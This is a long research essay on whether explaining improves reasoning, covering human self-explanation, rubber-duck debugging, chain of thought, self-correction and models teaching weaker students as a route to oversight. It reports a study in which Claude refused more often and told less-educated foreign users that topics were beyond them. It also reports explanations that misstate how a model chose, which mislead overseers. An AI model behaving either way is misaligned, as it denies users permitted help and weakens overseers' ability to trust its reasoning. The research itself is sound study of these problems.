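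Fox, Ericsson and Best tested the distinction in 2011 with a meta-analysis of 94 studies. According to the summary in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, people performed no differently when they merely voiced their thoughts, but they improved when they also had to give further information, such as an explanation. They explained their own thinking while they worked, without first seeing the right answer, which is closer to a model explaining as it solves a problem than most research on self-explanation is. The results are also more encouraging than those for the five-year-olds who defended their mistakes. However, both kinds of talking tended to slow people down, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

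One exception to the average comes from *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes* (Fox and Charness, 2010), in which older adults did better on Raven's Matrices, a test of reasoning with visual patterns, when they thought aloud. Putting a visual pattern into words may help some people keep track of it, even without a listener.

People who think aloud usually know that a researcher will hear every word, yet on average they do no better than people who work in silence. This suggests that being watched isn't enough to make people reason better. But researchers try to play down the audience, and little depends on what people say. An overseer who can reject the work might have a different effect.

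Some people are conscious of being heard when they think aloud. In *The Effects of Thinking Aloud on Participants during Search and Sensemaking*, Choi and Arguello (2026) asked 44 people to research the link between gut bacteria and health while thinking aloud, with a researcher in the room. Three people said afterwards that thinking aloud made them self-conscious, and one of them took the research more seriously to avoid sounding stupid. Eight said that it divided their attention, seven that it took extra time, and five that it helped them focus. Nobody did the task in silence for comparison, so these answers show only how thinking aloud felt, not whether it improved anyone's work.

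A chain of thought that an overseer happens to read is more like thinking aloud, while a solution written for the overseer is more like explaining. This analogy is loose because people can think without speaking, but a model's written steps are part of the computation that produces its answer.

### The rubber duck

Programmers use a form of self-explanation called rubber-duck debugging. In *The Pragmatic Programmer* (1999), Andrew Hunt and David Thomas recommended explaining a faulty program step by step to another person, who need only nod, like a rubber duck bobbing in a bath. Thomas had also known a research assistant who kept a rubber duck on his computer terminal. Many programmers now explain their code to a duck instead of a person.

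The following short program, in the language Python, should calculate the average of the scores that reach the pass mark:

```python
def average_of_passes(scores, pass_mark):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score >= pass_mark:
            total += score
        count += 1
    return total / count
```

With scores of 40, 60 and 80 and a pass mark of 50, the answer should be 70, the average of 60 and 80. The program returns about 46.7, which is below the pass mark and so can't be the average of passing scores.

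A programmer who describes what each line does will say that `count += 1` adds one to the count, which is true but doesn't reveal the mistake. To state the line's purpose, the programmer has to look at how the count is used. The last line divides the total by the count, so the count has to be the number of passing scores, and `count += 1` should run only when a score passes. The line above it is indented under the `if`, so it runs only for passing scores, but `count += 1` is indented less, so it runs for every score. As a result, the program adds up two scores and divides by three. Indenting `count += 1` to match the line above fixes the mistake.

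The programmer found the mistake by comparing what the line was for with what it did. Chi and colleagues drew a similar distinction between paraphrasing a sentence and working out something it had left unsaid. The corrected program still crashes if nobody passes, because the count stays at zero and the program divides by it. Explaining each line's purpose to a duck might never bring that case to mind, whereas a person, even a beginner, might ask what happens if everyone fails.

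There is little controlled evidence for rubber-duck debugging. In the meta-analysis by Bisra and colleagues, self-explanation had an average effect of 0.76 across nine results in computer science, but those results measure how much people learned, not how quickly they found bugs in their own programs. Chi and colleagues also cite research in which students who explained more while learning the programming language LISP solved more problems, but this is a correlation, as in the 1989 physics study.

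In *Robot Duck Debugging*, Parreira, Gillet and Leite (2023) had about a hundred people solve problems while talking either to a robot that behaved like an attentive listener or to a giant rubber duck. The people with the robot did no better. This suggests that signs of attention add little, but the experiment had no group that worked in silence, so it can't show whether talking to the duck helped. The reputation of rubber duck debugging rests mainly on the experience of programmers, who are more likely to remember the times when it worked. Developers have since tried a similar technique with language models, having them explain their own code to debug it.

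### When explaining does harm

Explaining directs attention to some things and away from others. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues describe an experiment on tax law in which prompts to explain led students to say more about the underlying principles but do fewer calculations. The students understood the principles better but became worse at applying the procedures. In another experiment, the prompts drew attention to procedures, and students' understanding of the concepts got worse. A good explanation can therefore still take effort away from what the task requires. In an experiment on word problems in primary school, prompts to explain had a negative effect on every measure, as large as −0.72 on one.

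Looking for a reason can also lead people to a rule that is too simple. In *The Hazards of Explanation*, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder (2013) had participants learn to categorise objects in one experiment and people in another. When a pattern held for every item, looking for it was a good way to learn. When the pattern had exceptions, participants who explained why items belonged to their categories learned more slowly or made more mistakes than those who didn't explain. The explainers kept looking for a general rule when memorising the exceptions would have worked better. A child makes a similar mistake after working out that English past tenses end in "-ed" and then saying "goed".

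The same tendency probably accounts for much of the benefit of explaining. In the experiment with toy bugs, children who looked for the whole pattern could solve a new kind of problem, while those who had learned only to repeat the first bug could not. So whether explaining helps depends partly on whether the material being explained really follows a general rule. A listener who knows little might make matters worse by accepting a neat rule, but these experiments had no such listener.

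Putting thoughts into words may also make it harder to solve insight problems, in which people have to give up a natural but mistaken assumption. In one such problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and people have to say when the lake was half covered. The answer is day 59, but many people start by halving 60. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993), in *Thoughts Beyond Words*, interrupted people who were working on insight problems. Some had to describe the strategies they had been using, and the others did something unrelated. Those who described their strategies solved significantly fewer problems, and a second experiment had the same result. Schooler and Melcher (1995), in *The ineffability of insight*, found that talking hurt performance on insight problems but not on problems that people can solve step by step.

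One possible reason is that insight depends on mental processes that people can't put into words, and talking keeps their attention on what they can say. Another is that describing a failing strategy makes people more committed to it. Either would be a problem for an overseer who asks for a running account of unfinished work.

Later experiments only partly support this effect. In one, people who thought aloud had solved as many insight problems by the end as people who worked in silence, but they were behind for more than half of the time allowed. Another experiment, which included the lilies problem and two other puzzles, found no sign that thinking aloud did harm. These participants only had to say their thoughts aloud, whereas Schooler and colleagues had stopped people partway through and asked them to describe their strategies. Being interrupted and having to describe a strategy may have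 done more harm than talking did.

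## Does a language model answer better when asked to explain itself?

A language model computes each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it, so it can build on intermediate results that it has written out. If it starts with its answer, it has to do all the computation before the first token.

Language models can answer much more accurately when they write the explanation before the answer. In *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025) asked five models to sort lists of eight numbers into two classes. To find a list's class, a model had to multiply each number by a fixed weight, add the products and check whether the total was above zero. When the models stated the class immediately, they were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When they wrote an explanation that went through the multiplications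 and ended with the class, they were right at least 99% of the time.

The explanation helped because it contained the calculation and came before the answer. If the models had guessed first, explaining could have helped only when they were allowed to change their guess.

### What a request for an explanation adds

On a graduate economics exam, *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that asking models for an explanation raised their accuracy from 49% to 56%, while the cost per correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents. Even without the request, 58% of responses contained an explanation, compared with 93% with it. If the request helped only by adding explanations where there would have been none, they raised accuracy on those responses by about 18 points. That estimate is probably too high, because the request may also have made the other explanations longer or more careful.

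Adding a red herring to a problem lowered the models' accuracy by 12 points, and requiring them to explain did not reduce the drop.

Models often reason without being asked, which makes it hard to find a fair baseline for step-by-step answers. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore compares step-by-step answers from 29 models with two baselines. In one, the researchers ask the model for only the final answer. In the other, they write the opening of the answer and usually stop the model after 16 more tokens, so it has almost no room to reason. The choice of baseline changes which models seem to gain most. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes models that keep reasoning even when told to answer directly or after being given the correct answer.

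Newer models may also benefit less from being asked to explain themselves. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) found that on school mathematics problems, recent small models did at least as well with a plain question as with instructions to reason step by step, apparently because they had already learned to reason that way in training.

The wording of a request can also simply act as a cue. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers edited a model's training data so that the phrase "Think duck duck goose" would act like an instruction to reason. Accuracy on a mathematics test with that phrase in the prompt rose from 6% to 17%. With "Think step by step", it rose from 12% to 15%. So if a model did better when told to explain something to a beginner, the reason might be that similar phrases appear near careful solutions in its training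 data, not that it was addressing a beginner's needs.

Most leading models are now reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before the response that the user sees. Such a model has usually settled on an answer before it starts writing an explanation, so the explanation itself comes too late to improve the answer. Knowing that it will have to explain could still affect the earlier reasoning, much as expecting to teach affects how people study.

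### Explaining code to find mistakes

The best-known attempt to improve a model's finished answer by having the model explain it is based on rubber-duck debugging. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) had models write a program, explain it piece by piece, compare the explanation with the task and revise the program if the two didn't match.

In one example, the task was to list countries where both English and French are official languages. The model's database query found countries where people speak both. When the model explained the query, it described a list of countries "with both English and French as languages". This description lacked the word "official" from the question, and the model added the missing condition.

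The table compares the first attempt with two kinds of revision. In the first, the model judged whether its program was right and tried again if it thought not. In the second, it also explained the program. The models got no test results showing whether their programs worked, although in the database task they could see part of what their query returned.

| Task | Model | First attempt | Judging only | Judging and explaining |
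|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Codex | 81.3% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| Database queries | GPT-3.5 | 71.1% | 72.2% | 72.2% |
| Database queries | GPT-4 | 73.2% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
| Translating C++ into Python | Codex | 80.4% | 83.4% | 83.9% |
| Translating C++ into Python | GPT-3.5 | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.1% |
| Translating C++ into Python | GPT-4 | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.0% |
| Writing Python | Codex | 61.4% | 57.6% | 64.4% |
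| Writing Python | GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 68.2% | 68.2% |
| Writing Python | GPT-4 | 72.8% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

Explaining helped Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, but added almost nothing for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 improved by 3.2 points when writing Python, whether or not it explained itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that the two newer models were too confident in their first attempts when they had no test results, and that Codex was better at following the worked examples of debugging in the prompt.

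Codex's gain on database queries may remain when explaining is compared with voting. Explaining and revising a single query was as accurate as taking the most common result among 16. But this comparison leaves out the extra text that the explanations required.

Outside information helped more than explanation did. When Codex could see from test results which of its translations had failed, its accuracy rose from 80.4% to 89.3% without any explanation. Accuracy reached 91.6% with the full test results in the prompt, and 92.5% when Codex also explained the code.

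### Can newer models correct themselves?

GPT-3.5's answers got worse when Huang and colleagues had it review them without outside help. Evidence on newer models is more mixed. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction without outside help, especially on complex tasks. But *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes a growing body of research as showing that self-correction is limited without external feedback.

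Reasoning models already check their work as they write, so a further review may catch fewer errors. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* reports that one such model, Phi-4-reasoning, was 74.0% accurate at one stage of answering and revising questions about cause and effect and 78.3% accurate at another, but the paper doesn't treat such differences as statistically established.

Models can recover from some mistakes partway through a solution. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. All the models sometimes noticed and corrected the error, including those not advertised as self-correcting. Still, every model except DeepSeek's R1 lost a meaningful amount of accuracy. A planted error may be easier to notice than one that follows from the model's own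 misunderstanding.

One 2026 finding fits poorly with the idea that a strong model benefits from explaining itself. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports that, in a study by Li, weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones did. This doesn't mean that stronger models are worse at spotting any given mistake, because they avoid the easy ones and the mistakes they still make are harder to find. An explanation would have to expose those harder mistakes, and a listener who knows less than the model is unlikely to see them either.

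### Does it matter who the explanation is for?

The most direct test would have a model write an explanation before each answer to the same set of problems, changing only the reader (a child, a beginner, an expert or nobody). Researchers have hardly run this test. *Position is Power* (2025) notes that prompts describing the audience "remain understudied", and the closest experiments all differ from this test in an important way.

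The study by Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, comes nearest to testing whether a weaker listener helps. They gave open models 2,410 multiple-choice questions and 162 roles, such as lawyer, mother or software engineer. Some prompts told the model it was talking to a person in that role, and others told it to take on the role itself. Naming an audience led to slightly higher accuracy than assigning the model a role, but no role significantly improved accuracy over the question alone, and some lowered it. The roles are also a poor guide to how much the listener knows, because a fireman and a lawyer, for example, know different things and neither is simply a weaker version of the other.

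In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) varied education more directly by putting a short biography of the user before each question. In one experiment, they changed the user's level of education but kept hobbies and other details the same. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 science questions.

| User described in the prompt | GPT-4 | Claude Opus | Llama 3 8B |
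|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

None of these results suggests that models answer better when the user is less knowledgeable. GPT-4's results hardly changed, Claude did worse for less educated users, and Llama did worse with every biography, though among the American users it did worst for the more educated one. The models were told to give only an answer choice, so the experiment shows how they treat different users but not what happens when they explain something to those users.

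Refusals account for some of the lower scores. Across the study's two sets of questions, Claude refused to answer about 11% of the time when the prompt described the user as a less educated foreigner, compared with 3.6% when it didn't describe the user. Some refusals told the user that the subject was outside their experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may be partly responsible, because raters who know little about a topic may prefer answers that confirm what they already believe. If so, training on ratings from weak overseers could make a model less accurate for people like them.

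More recent work mostly measures whether explanations are complete or suit the reader, and an explanation can do both and still lead to a wrong answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares six models' advice on giving up smoking. Five of them left out more key facts when the user claimed to be an expert than when the user was a novice. A less knowledgeable listener may therefore get a more complete explanation, although the experts in this experiment also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history. In *ExPerT* (2026), people were more satisfied with answers that fitted their expertise, and *ELI-Why* (2025) studies how well explanations suit readers with different levels of education.

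The direct test will need many versions of each prompt. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) cites earlier research in which minor changes in wording shifted accuracy by several percentage points. Shifts that large could easily hide an effect of the listener or be mistaken for one.

### Learning from a copy of itself

Researchers can also study the capability gap by varying the strength of a model's conversation partner. In *Socratic Students* by Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), a small student model asked a teacher model up to five questions about a problem. The teacher could give hints but not the answer. The researchers mainly used problems that the student had usually failed and the teacher could solve. After each reply, the student made five attempts at the answer, and the researchers measured how often at least one was right.

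The student's score on mathematics rose from 10% to 96% over the conversation when its teacher was about ten times its size. The improvement was nearly identical when the teacher was a copy of the student. The copy had no extra knowledge to pass on, which suggests that the improvement came from the format of the conversation rather than a difference in strength.

Ambati and colleagues suggest that reasoning in a conversation works better than reasoning alone, but they did not test this. The student's starting score came from answers without written reasoning, whereas the conversation added intermediate steps to its input, so an ordinary chain of thought might have brought much of the same benefit. The student was also the one asking questions, so even a better comparison would not show what a teacher gains from explaining to someone weaker.

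On programming problems, the teacher's strength did matter. The two largest teachers raised the student's score by about 30 and 40 points, while a teacher identical to the student and one twice its size each lowered the score. Ambati and colleagues think the weaker teachers could solve the problems themselves but explained them badly and led the student in unhelpful directions.

### When writing out the reasoning lowers accuracy

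In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where a chain of thought makes models perform worse. They chose six tasks on which deliberation makes people perform worse, and predicted that a chain of thought would harm models on three of them, where the difficulty seemed to come from language or overgeneralising. On the other three, people seemed to struggle for reasons that don't apply to models, such as limited memory.

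In the first of the three tasks where reasoning hurt, models saw 15 strings of letters that followed a hidden set of rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them. People can often do this without being able to state the rules. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered directly and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Most of the other models lost between 2 and 9 points, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not get significantly worse. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 57.7% on a subset where GPT-4o had scored 94.0% without reasoning. These are different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

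The second task was to pick out a face from five similar ones. All six models did worse when they described their reasoning, and five of the drops were statistically significant. Descriptions such as "brown eyes" and "short hair" didn't help, because they fitted every face.

The third was based on an experiment by Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, in which explaining slowed people down when a pattern had exceptions. Models had to learn to sort ten vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, but each vehicle also had a unique colour, so a model could remember the right answer for each. GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes through the list on average when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first. It kept applying the general rule even though the correct answers were in its input.

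This failure matters for an overseer who wants reasons. "Most vehicles with this feature belong to group A" sounds like a better explanation than "I remember that the green one belongs to group A", but the second leads to more right answers.

In the published version of their paper, Liu and colleagues describe the effects of reasoning on the remaining three tasks as mixed. GPT-4o improved from 53% to 94% on one set of questions about whether two statements contradict each other. Three of the four models mostly improved at choosing the best of four flats from long lists of features. People in an earlier experiment had chosen worse after deliberating, but they had to rely on memory, while the models could consult the whole list.

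Later results also depend on the task and the model. *BrainBench* (2026) found that extra reasoning helped models understand what someone meant in a social situation, but on some trick questions and questions about everyday physics it could lead them to abandon a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested whether models can work out what other people believe or want. Models failed more often when their reasoning was longer, and limiting its length helped, which suggests that the length contributed to the failures and was not just a sign of harder questions.

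Some losses may come from trouble producing a valid answer rather than from worse reasoning. In *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (2026), a prompt to reason raised one model's accuracy on a set of spatial problems from 10% to 43% and lowered another's by 16 points. At a different level of the test, models had to answer in a strict data format, and reasoning first made 11 of 13 models worse at producing it. One model's rate of valid output fell from 70% to 7%. Such a model may have reasoned well and then run out of space for its answer.

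### Does the explanation reflect the reasoning?

A model's explanation could be plausible but have little connection to how the model reached its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by checking whether explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. Another model then predicts the first model's judgement of a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

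They measure the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

(accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If an observer predicts 70% of the judgements correctly without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have closed 9 of the remaining 30 points, or 30% of the gap. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap. The benefit was smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6% on average, and largest for predicting diabetes, at 43%.

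The explanations therefore carry information, but another model can supply most of it. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained. It fell by 2 to 4 points, for instance from 36% to 32% for the GPT-5 family. The drop was small but occurred in all five model families, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own decisions that an outsider lacks.

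Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. It swerved when the men and women changed places, so an overseer who accepted the stated principle would have misunderstood how the model was choosing.

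People also find some explanations more useful than others. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants predicted a model's next answer best when its explanation stated a criterion they could apply to the new question.

Being able to predict what a model will do from its explanation doesn't show that writing the explanation improved the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) provides more direct evidence by estimating how much each written step changes a model's chance of success. With a model's reasoning mode turned on, 61% of responses were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, up from 24%. Hardly any of the improvement came from responses that began badly and recovered. When the prompt included a hint about the answer, most of the steps a small reasoning model wrote made no important difference to its answer. Rewriting those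 steps for a beginner might make them easier to read but would be unlikely to change the answer.

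## Can a weaker student's results show which of a model's answers are right?

Even when explaining an answer doesn't change it, the explanation may help show whether the answer is right. If a student follows the same reasoning on similar problems and keeps getting them wrong, the reasoning probably contains a mistake. Ning and colleagues built on this idea in the first direct attempt to have large language models learn to reason by teaching. An earlier method, in *Learning from Teaching Regularization* (2024), penalised a teacher model during training if it was hard for student models to imitate, but those students copied the teacher's behaviour and didn't learn from written explanations.

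Ning and colleagues tried three ways of using a student's exam results, modelled on how human tutors learn from their pupils. They used the results to help choose among the teacher's answers, to guide the teacher in rewriting its examples, and as a score for training the teacher.

### Voting by exam score

To choose an answer, the teacher solves the same problem many times. Each solution goes into a student model's prompt as a worked example, and the student attempts several similar problems. The share it gets right is the solution's exam score. The student's weights don't change, so it starts afresh with every solution. The method adds up the exam scores of all the solutions that reached the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total.

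Suppose the teacher writes five solutions. Three say the answer is A, and a student who reads any one of them gets 2 of 9 exam questions right. The other two say B, and a student who reads either one gets 8 of 9 right. A majority vote picks A by three to two. If each solution's vote is weighted by the student's score, A gets 3 × 2/9 = 6/9 and B gets 2 × 8/9 = 16/9, so B wins. A mistake can still win the weighted vote if enough solutions repeat it. If nine solutions said A instead of three, A would get 18/9 and beat B.

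Ning and colleagues tested this on 181 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. The teacher wrote 256 solutions to each problem. After reading each solution, the student made three attempts at each of three variants of the problem with different numbers. With GPT-4o as the teacher and the smaller GPT-4o mini as the student, a single answer from GPT-4o was right 87.84% of the time, a majority vote 91.71%, and the weighted vote 96.69%. The weighted vote solved nine more problems than the majority vote.

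| Teacher | Student | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | 91.71% | 96.69% |
| GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | 91.71% | 95.03% |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 81.77% | 87.85% |
| Llama 3 70B | Mistral 7B | 81.77% | 85.08% |
| GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 8B | 77.90% | 83.43% |
| GPT-3.5 | Mistral 7B | 77.90% | 83.43% |
| Llama 3 8B | Itself | 64.64% | 82.87% |
| Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | 40.88% | 53.59% |

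The exams take a lot of computation, since 256 solutions lead to 2,304 student answers per problem. But extra computation can't be the whole explanation, because a smaller version with only 24 solutions still reached 94.36%. In that version, the teacher and student together write 240 answers, fewer than the 256 in the majority vote, and GPT-4o mini writes most of them. Other pairs gained less from it, and GPT-3.5 teaching Mistral 7B beat the majority vote by only 0.17 points, which could easily be chance.

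The improvement comes from selecting among the teacher's solutions. The teacher finishes all of them before the student reads any, and it is never given the student's results.

### The answers to the exam

The exams also use information that the majority vote doesn't have, because Ning and colleagues marked them against the known answers to the variants.

For example, suppose the problem is to find how many handshakes take place if ten people all shake hands with one another. A faulty solution multiplies 10 by 9 and gets 90, counting every handshake twice. A student who copies this method for twelve people gets 132, but the correct answer in the key is 66. The student only has to apply the method to new numbers for a comparison with the key to reveal the mistake.

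Huang and colleagues used an answer key to stop GPT-3.5 from revising answers that were already right. The key here is less direct, because it covers variants of the problem and not the problem itself. A student can also fail for reasons unrelated to the method. But when the variants need exactly the same method, their answers are strong evidence about whether it works.

Without an answer key, a student that follows whatever it reads could be a poor judge of which answers are right. Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) found in *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?* that explanations from larger models made smaller models more accurate, but that deliberately misleading explanations could reduce a student's accuracy to chance.

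A fairer baseline would use the same answer key without any teaching. For instance, the teacher could apply each of its own methods to the variants and keep the methods that gave the right answers. Llama 3 8B did almost exactly this when it taught itself, and it gained 18 points. Ning and colleagues compared their method with having the teacher rate its own answers. In a smaller test with 70 problems and GPT-4 as both teacher and student, choosing by these ratings gave 68.57% accuracy, and the weighted vote gave 72.86%. But the ratings didn't use the key either, so this comparison can't separate the benefit of teaching from the benefit of knowing the answers.

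The need for an answer key also limits the method's use on unsolved problems, because an overseer will rarely have several versions of such a problem with known answers. Marking the exams against the most common answer would remove that need, but it might reward solutions that repeat a common mistake.

Programming comes closer to a realistic case, because programmers often have tests even when they have no reference solution. Ning and colleagues had models write eight programs for each problem in a set from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The student used each program as an example while solving related problems, and each program's exam score was based on how the student's solutions did on a few visible test cases. On a problem about predicting the winner of a game, GPT-3.5's programs passed 65% of the hidden tests on average. When GPT-3.5 was also the student, the program with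 the best exam score passed all of them.

### Does the student have to be weaker?

The largest gains on the mathematics problems came from pairs in which the student was not weaker. Llama 3 8B gained 18 points over a majority vote by teaching itself, and Mistral 7B gained 13 by teaching the stronger Llama 3 8B. The pairs with a weaker student gained between 3 and 6 points, but their teachers were already better and had less room to improve. When GPT-4o taught GPT-4o mini, the weighted vote corrected 9 of the 15 problems that GPT-4o's majority vote got wrong, a larger share than Llama 3 8B corrected by teaching itself.

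Comparing different students of the same teacher avoids this difficulty. GPT-4o did slightly better with GPT-4o mini as its student than with Llama 3 8B, and Llama 3 70B did better with Llama 3 8B than with the weaker Mistral 7B. GPT-3.5 did equally well with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. In the test with 70 problems, GPT-4 reached 72.86% whether it taught itself or GPT-3.5. Some of these differences amount to only a few problems, but the weaker student never gave a better result in the weighted vote.

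These findings are still useful for oversight because they show that a weaker model's exam results can improve a strong model's answers. But they give no reason to prefer a weak student when a strong one is available.

On hard programming problems, a weak student's results could be a much worse guide to which solutions are right. One problem asked how many ways a group of people can all wear different hats. GPT-3.5's programs passed 37% of the hidden tests on average. The program that scored best when GPT-3.5 taught itself passed 92%, but the one that scored best with Llama 3 8B as the student passed none. Ning and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B could hardly solve this set of problems. If a student fails nearly every exam whichever solution it is shown, its scores can't be used to tell good solutions from bad ones.

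A recent experiment with AI agents had a similar result. In *Teaching the Harness*, Liu and Wu (2026) had stronger models write short lessons for weaker ones on tasks such as renaming files, and kept a lesson only if it raised the student's success on practice tasks. None of the lessons written for the smallest student, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, were kept, and it succeeded 11.7% of the time with or without teaching.

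### A good solution or a suitable one

A student's exam score depends partly on how well the solution suits that student. In the programming experiments, Ning and colleagues found that students were better at following solutions from a model in their own family. *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) similarly found that explanations worked better as examples when they resembled the ones the student would have written. This may be one reason Llama 3 8B benefited so much from teaching itself.

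Suitability also matters when students learn by changing their weights. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), five student models trained on solutions from eleven teachers. A measure of how well the solutions suited a student correlated with the student's later performance at 0.86 on average, and predicted it better than the accuracy of the solutions' answers or another model's rating of their quality. A correct solution can therefore get a low score because it is unfamiliar to the student, and a weaker student may find more of a strong model's solutions unfamiliar.

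The exam problems must also closely resemble the original. When Ning and colleagues replaced the variants with the two most similar problems they could find in MATH's training set, the method helped only where those problems were very close to the original. For the 5% of problems with the closest matches, accuracy was 24% higher in relative terms than with a majority vote (for example, 62% instead of 50%). For problems without a close match, using the exam scores could be less accurate than a majority vote, because a student's failure on a geometry problem is little evidence about whether an algebra solution is right.

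### Rewriting examples after a student's mistakes

In another experiment, Ning and colleagues had a teacher model, Llama 3 70B, write eight examples of how to recognise false political statements. Students used these examples to judge other statements. The teacher then read the statements they had misjudged, suggested why its examples had misled them, and wrote new examples. The researchers kept the examples that most helped the teacher judge statements whose correct labels they knew.

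The table shows the teacher's own F1 score on statements reserved for testing, measured after each round. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if the teacher catches most false statements and raises few false alarms.

| Student | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher itself | 61.1 | 62.0 | 64.5 | 65.4 | 64.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 62.2 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
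| Both of these and Mistral 7B | 63.7 | 64.5 | 65.5 | 66.2 | 67.1 |

This is the fairest test of a weaker student in the study. The teacher is the same in every row and always has access to correct labels, so the labels can't explain the differences between rows. Teaching Llama 3 8B gave better results than the teacher teaching itself in four of the five rounds, by 4 points after the second and 1.4 after the fifth, but slightly worse results in the fourth. On a second task, recognising hasty generalisations, the teacher finished at 82.7 with the weaker student and at 82.3 both with itself and with all three. A weaker student may therefore help a little, at least in the early rounds.

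Ning and colleagues suspect that this is because a different model makes different mistakes. In one round of the second task, the teacher named three causes of Llama 3 8B's mistakes, such as trouble with everyday language and humour. Each cause also applied to 37% to 45% of the teacher's own mistakes, and after the teacher rewrote its examples, its mistakes of these kinds fell by 6% to 13%. But the largest fall, 24%, was for a cause the teacher had found by studying its own mistakes. Llama 3 70B also sorted the mistakes by cause, which makes these figures less reliable.

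Here the teacher's answers improve because its prompt contains better text, which is the most literal of the three meanings of improvement. The teacher's weights don't change, so the benefit lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. Explaining alone doesn't produce this benefit, because the feedback behind it also includes which judgements were wrong.

### Training on the student's results

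Only one of the three methods changes the teacher's weights. Ning and colleagues had the teacher, Llama 3 8B, write 32 solutions to each of 1,564 problems. Half of a solution's score depended on whether its answer was right, and half on a student's exam results. They then paired solutions with clearly different scores and trained the teacher to prefer the higher-scoring one.

The exam results make it possible to rank solutions that have the same answer. Two right solutions with exam scores of 90% and 20% would get totals of 0.95 and 0.60, a large enough difference to form a pair. If only right answers counted, both would get the same score and the difference between them would not affect training. In one real pair, both solutions correctly divided −49 by 7. The preferred one used the fact that 7 times −7 is −49, while the other repeatedly subtracted 7 from 49 until it reached 0.

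On 500 test problems, the original model got 29.0% right. Training on correctness alone raised this to 30.4%, and adding the exam results raised it to 32.2%. The exam results added 1.8 points, or nine problems. That gain would be statistically significant only if there were fewer than about 20 problems that only one of the two trained models solved, and separately trained models would probably differ on more.

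If the difference is real, this is improvement in the most demanding sense. But the student was another copy of Llama 3 8B, so the experiment provides no evidence about weaker listeners.

A larger experiment found a more convincing gain. Mei, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Good Reasoning Makes Good Demonstrations*, measure how useful a solution is as a worked example by checking whether it makes good solutions to other problems more probable:

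usefulness = average of [log P(good solution, with the example) − log P(good solution, without it)]

P is the probability that the model would write a particular good solution. If the example doubles this probability for every solution, its usefulness is log 2, or about 0.69. This measure doesn't require an exam, but it requires a collection of good solutions, which came from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1.

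Mei and colleagues compared this measure with another model's ratings of the reasoning, using only solutions with right answers. The correlation was 0.41 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 0.44 for one with 7 billion. The ratings were almost unrelated to the number of other solutions that reached the same answer, with correlations of 0.08 and 0.11. A solution's value as a lesson can therefore indicate differences in the quality of reasoning that the final answer doesn't show.

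Calculating this for every solution during training would be too slow. Instead, Mei and colleagues had the model attempt each problem eight times and rewarded right answers as usual. For six of the attempts, the prompt included one of DeepSeek-R1's solutions to another problem. A model that has just read a good solution is more likely to write one that would make a good example. Mei and colleagues prove that this method amounts to giving more weight to right solutions that are more useful as examples, assuming the example's question carries no information about the new problem.

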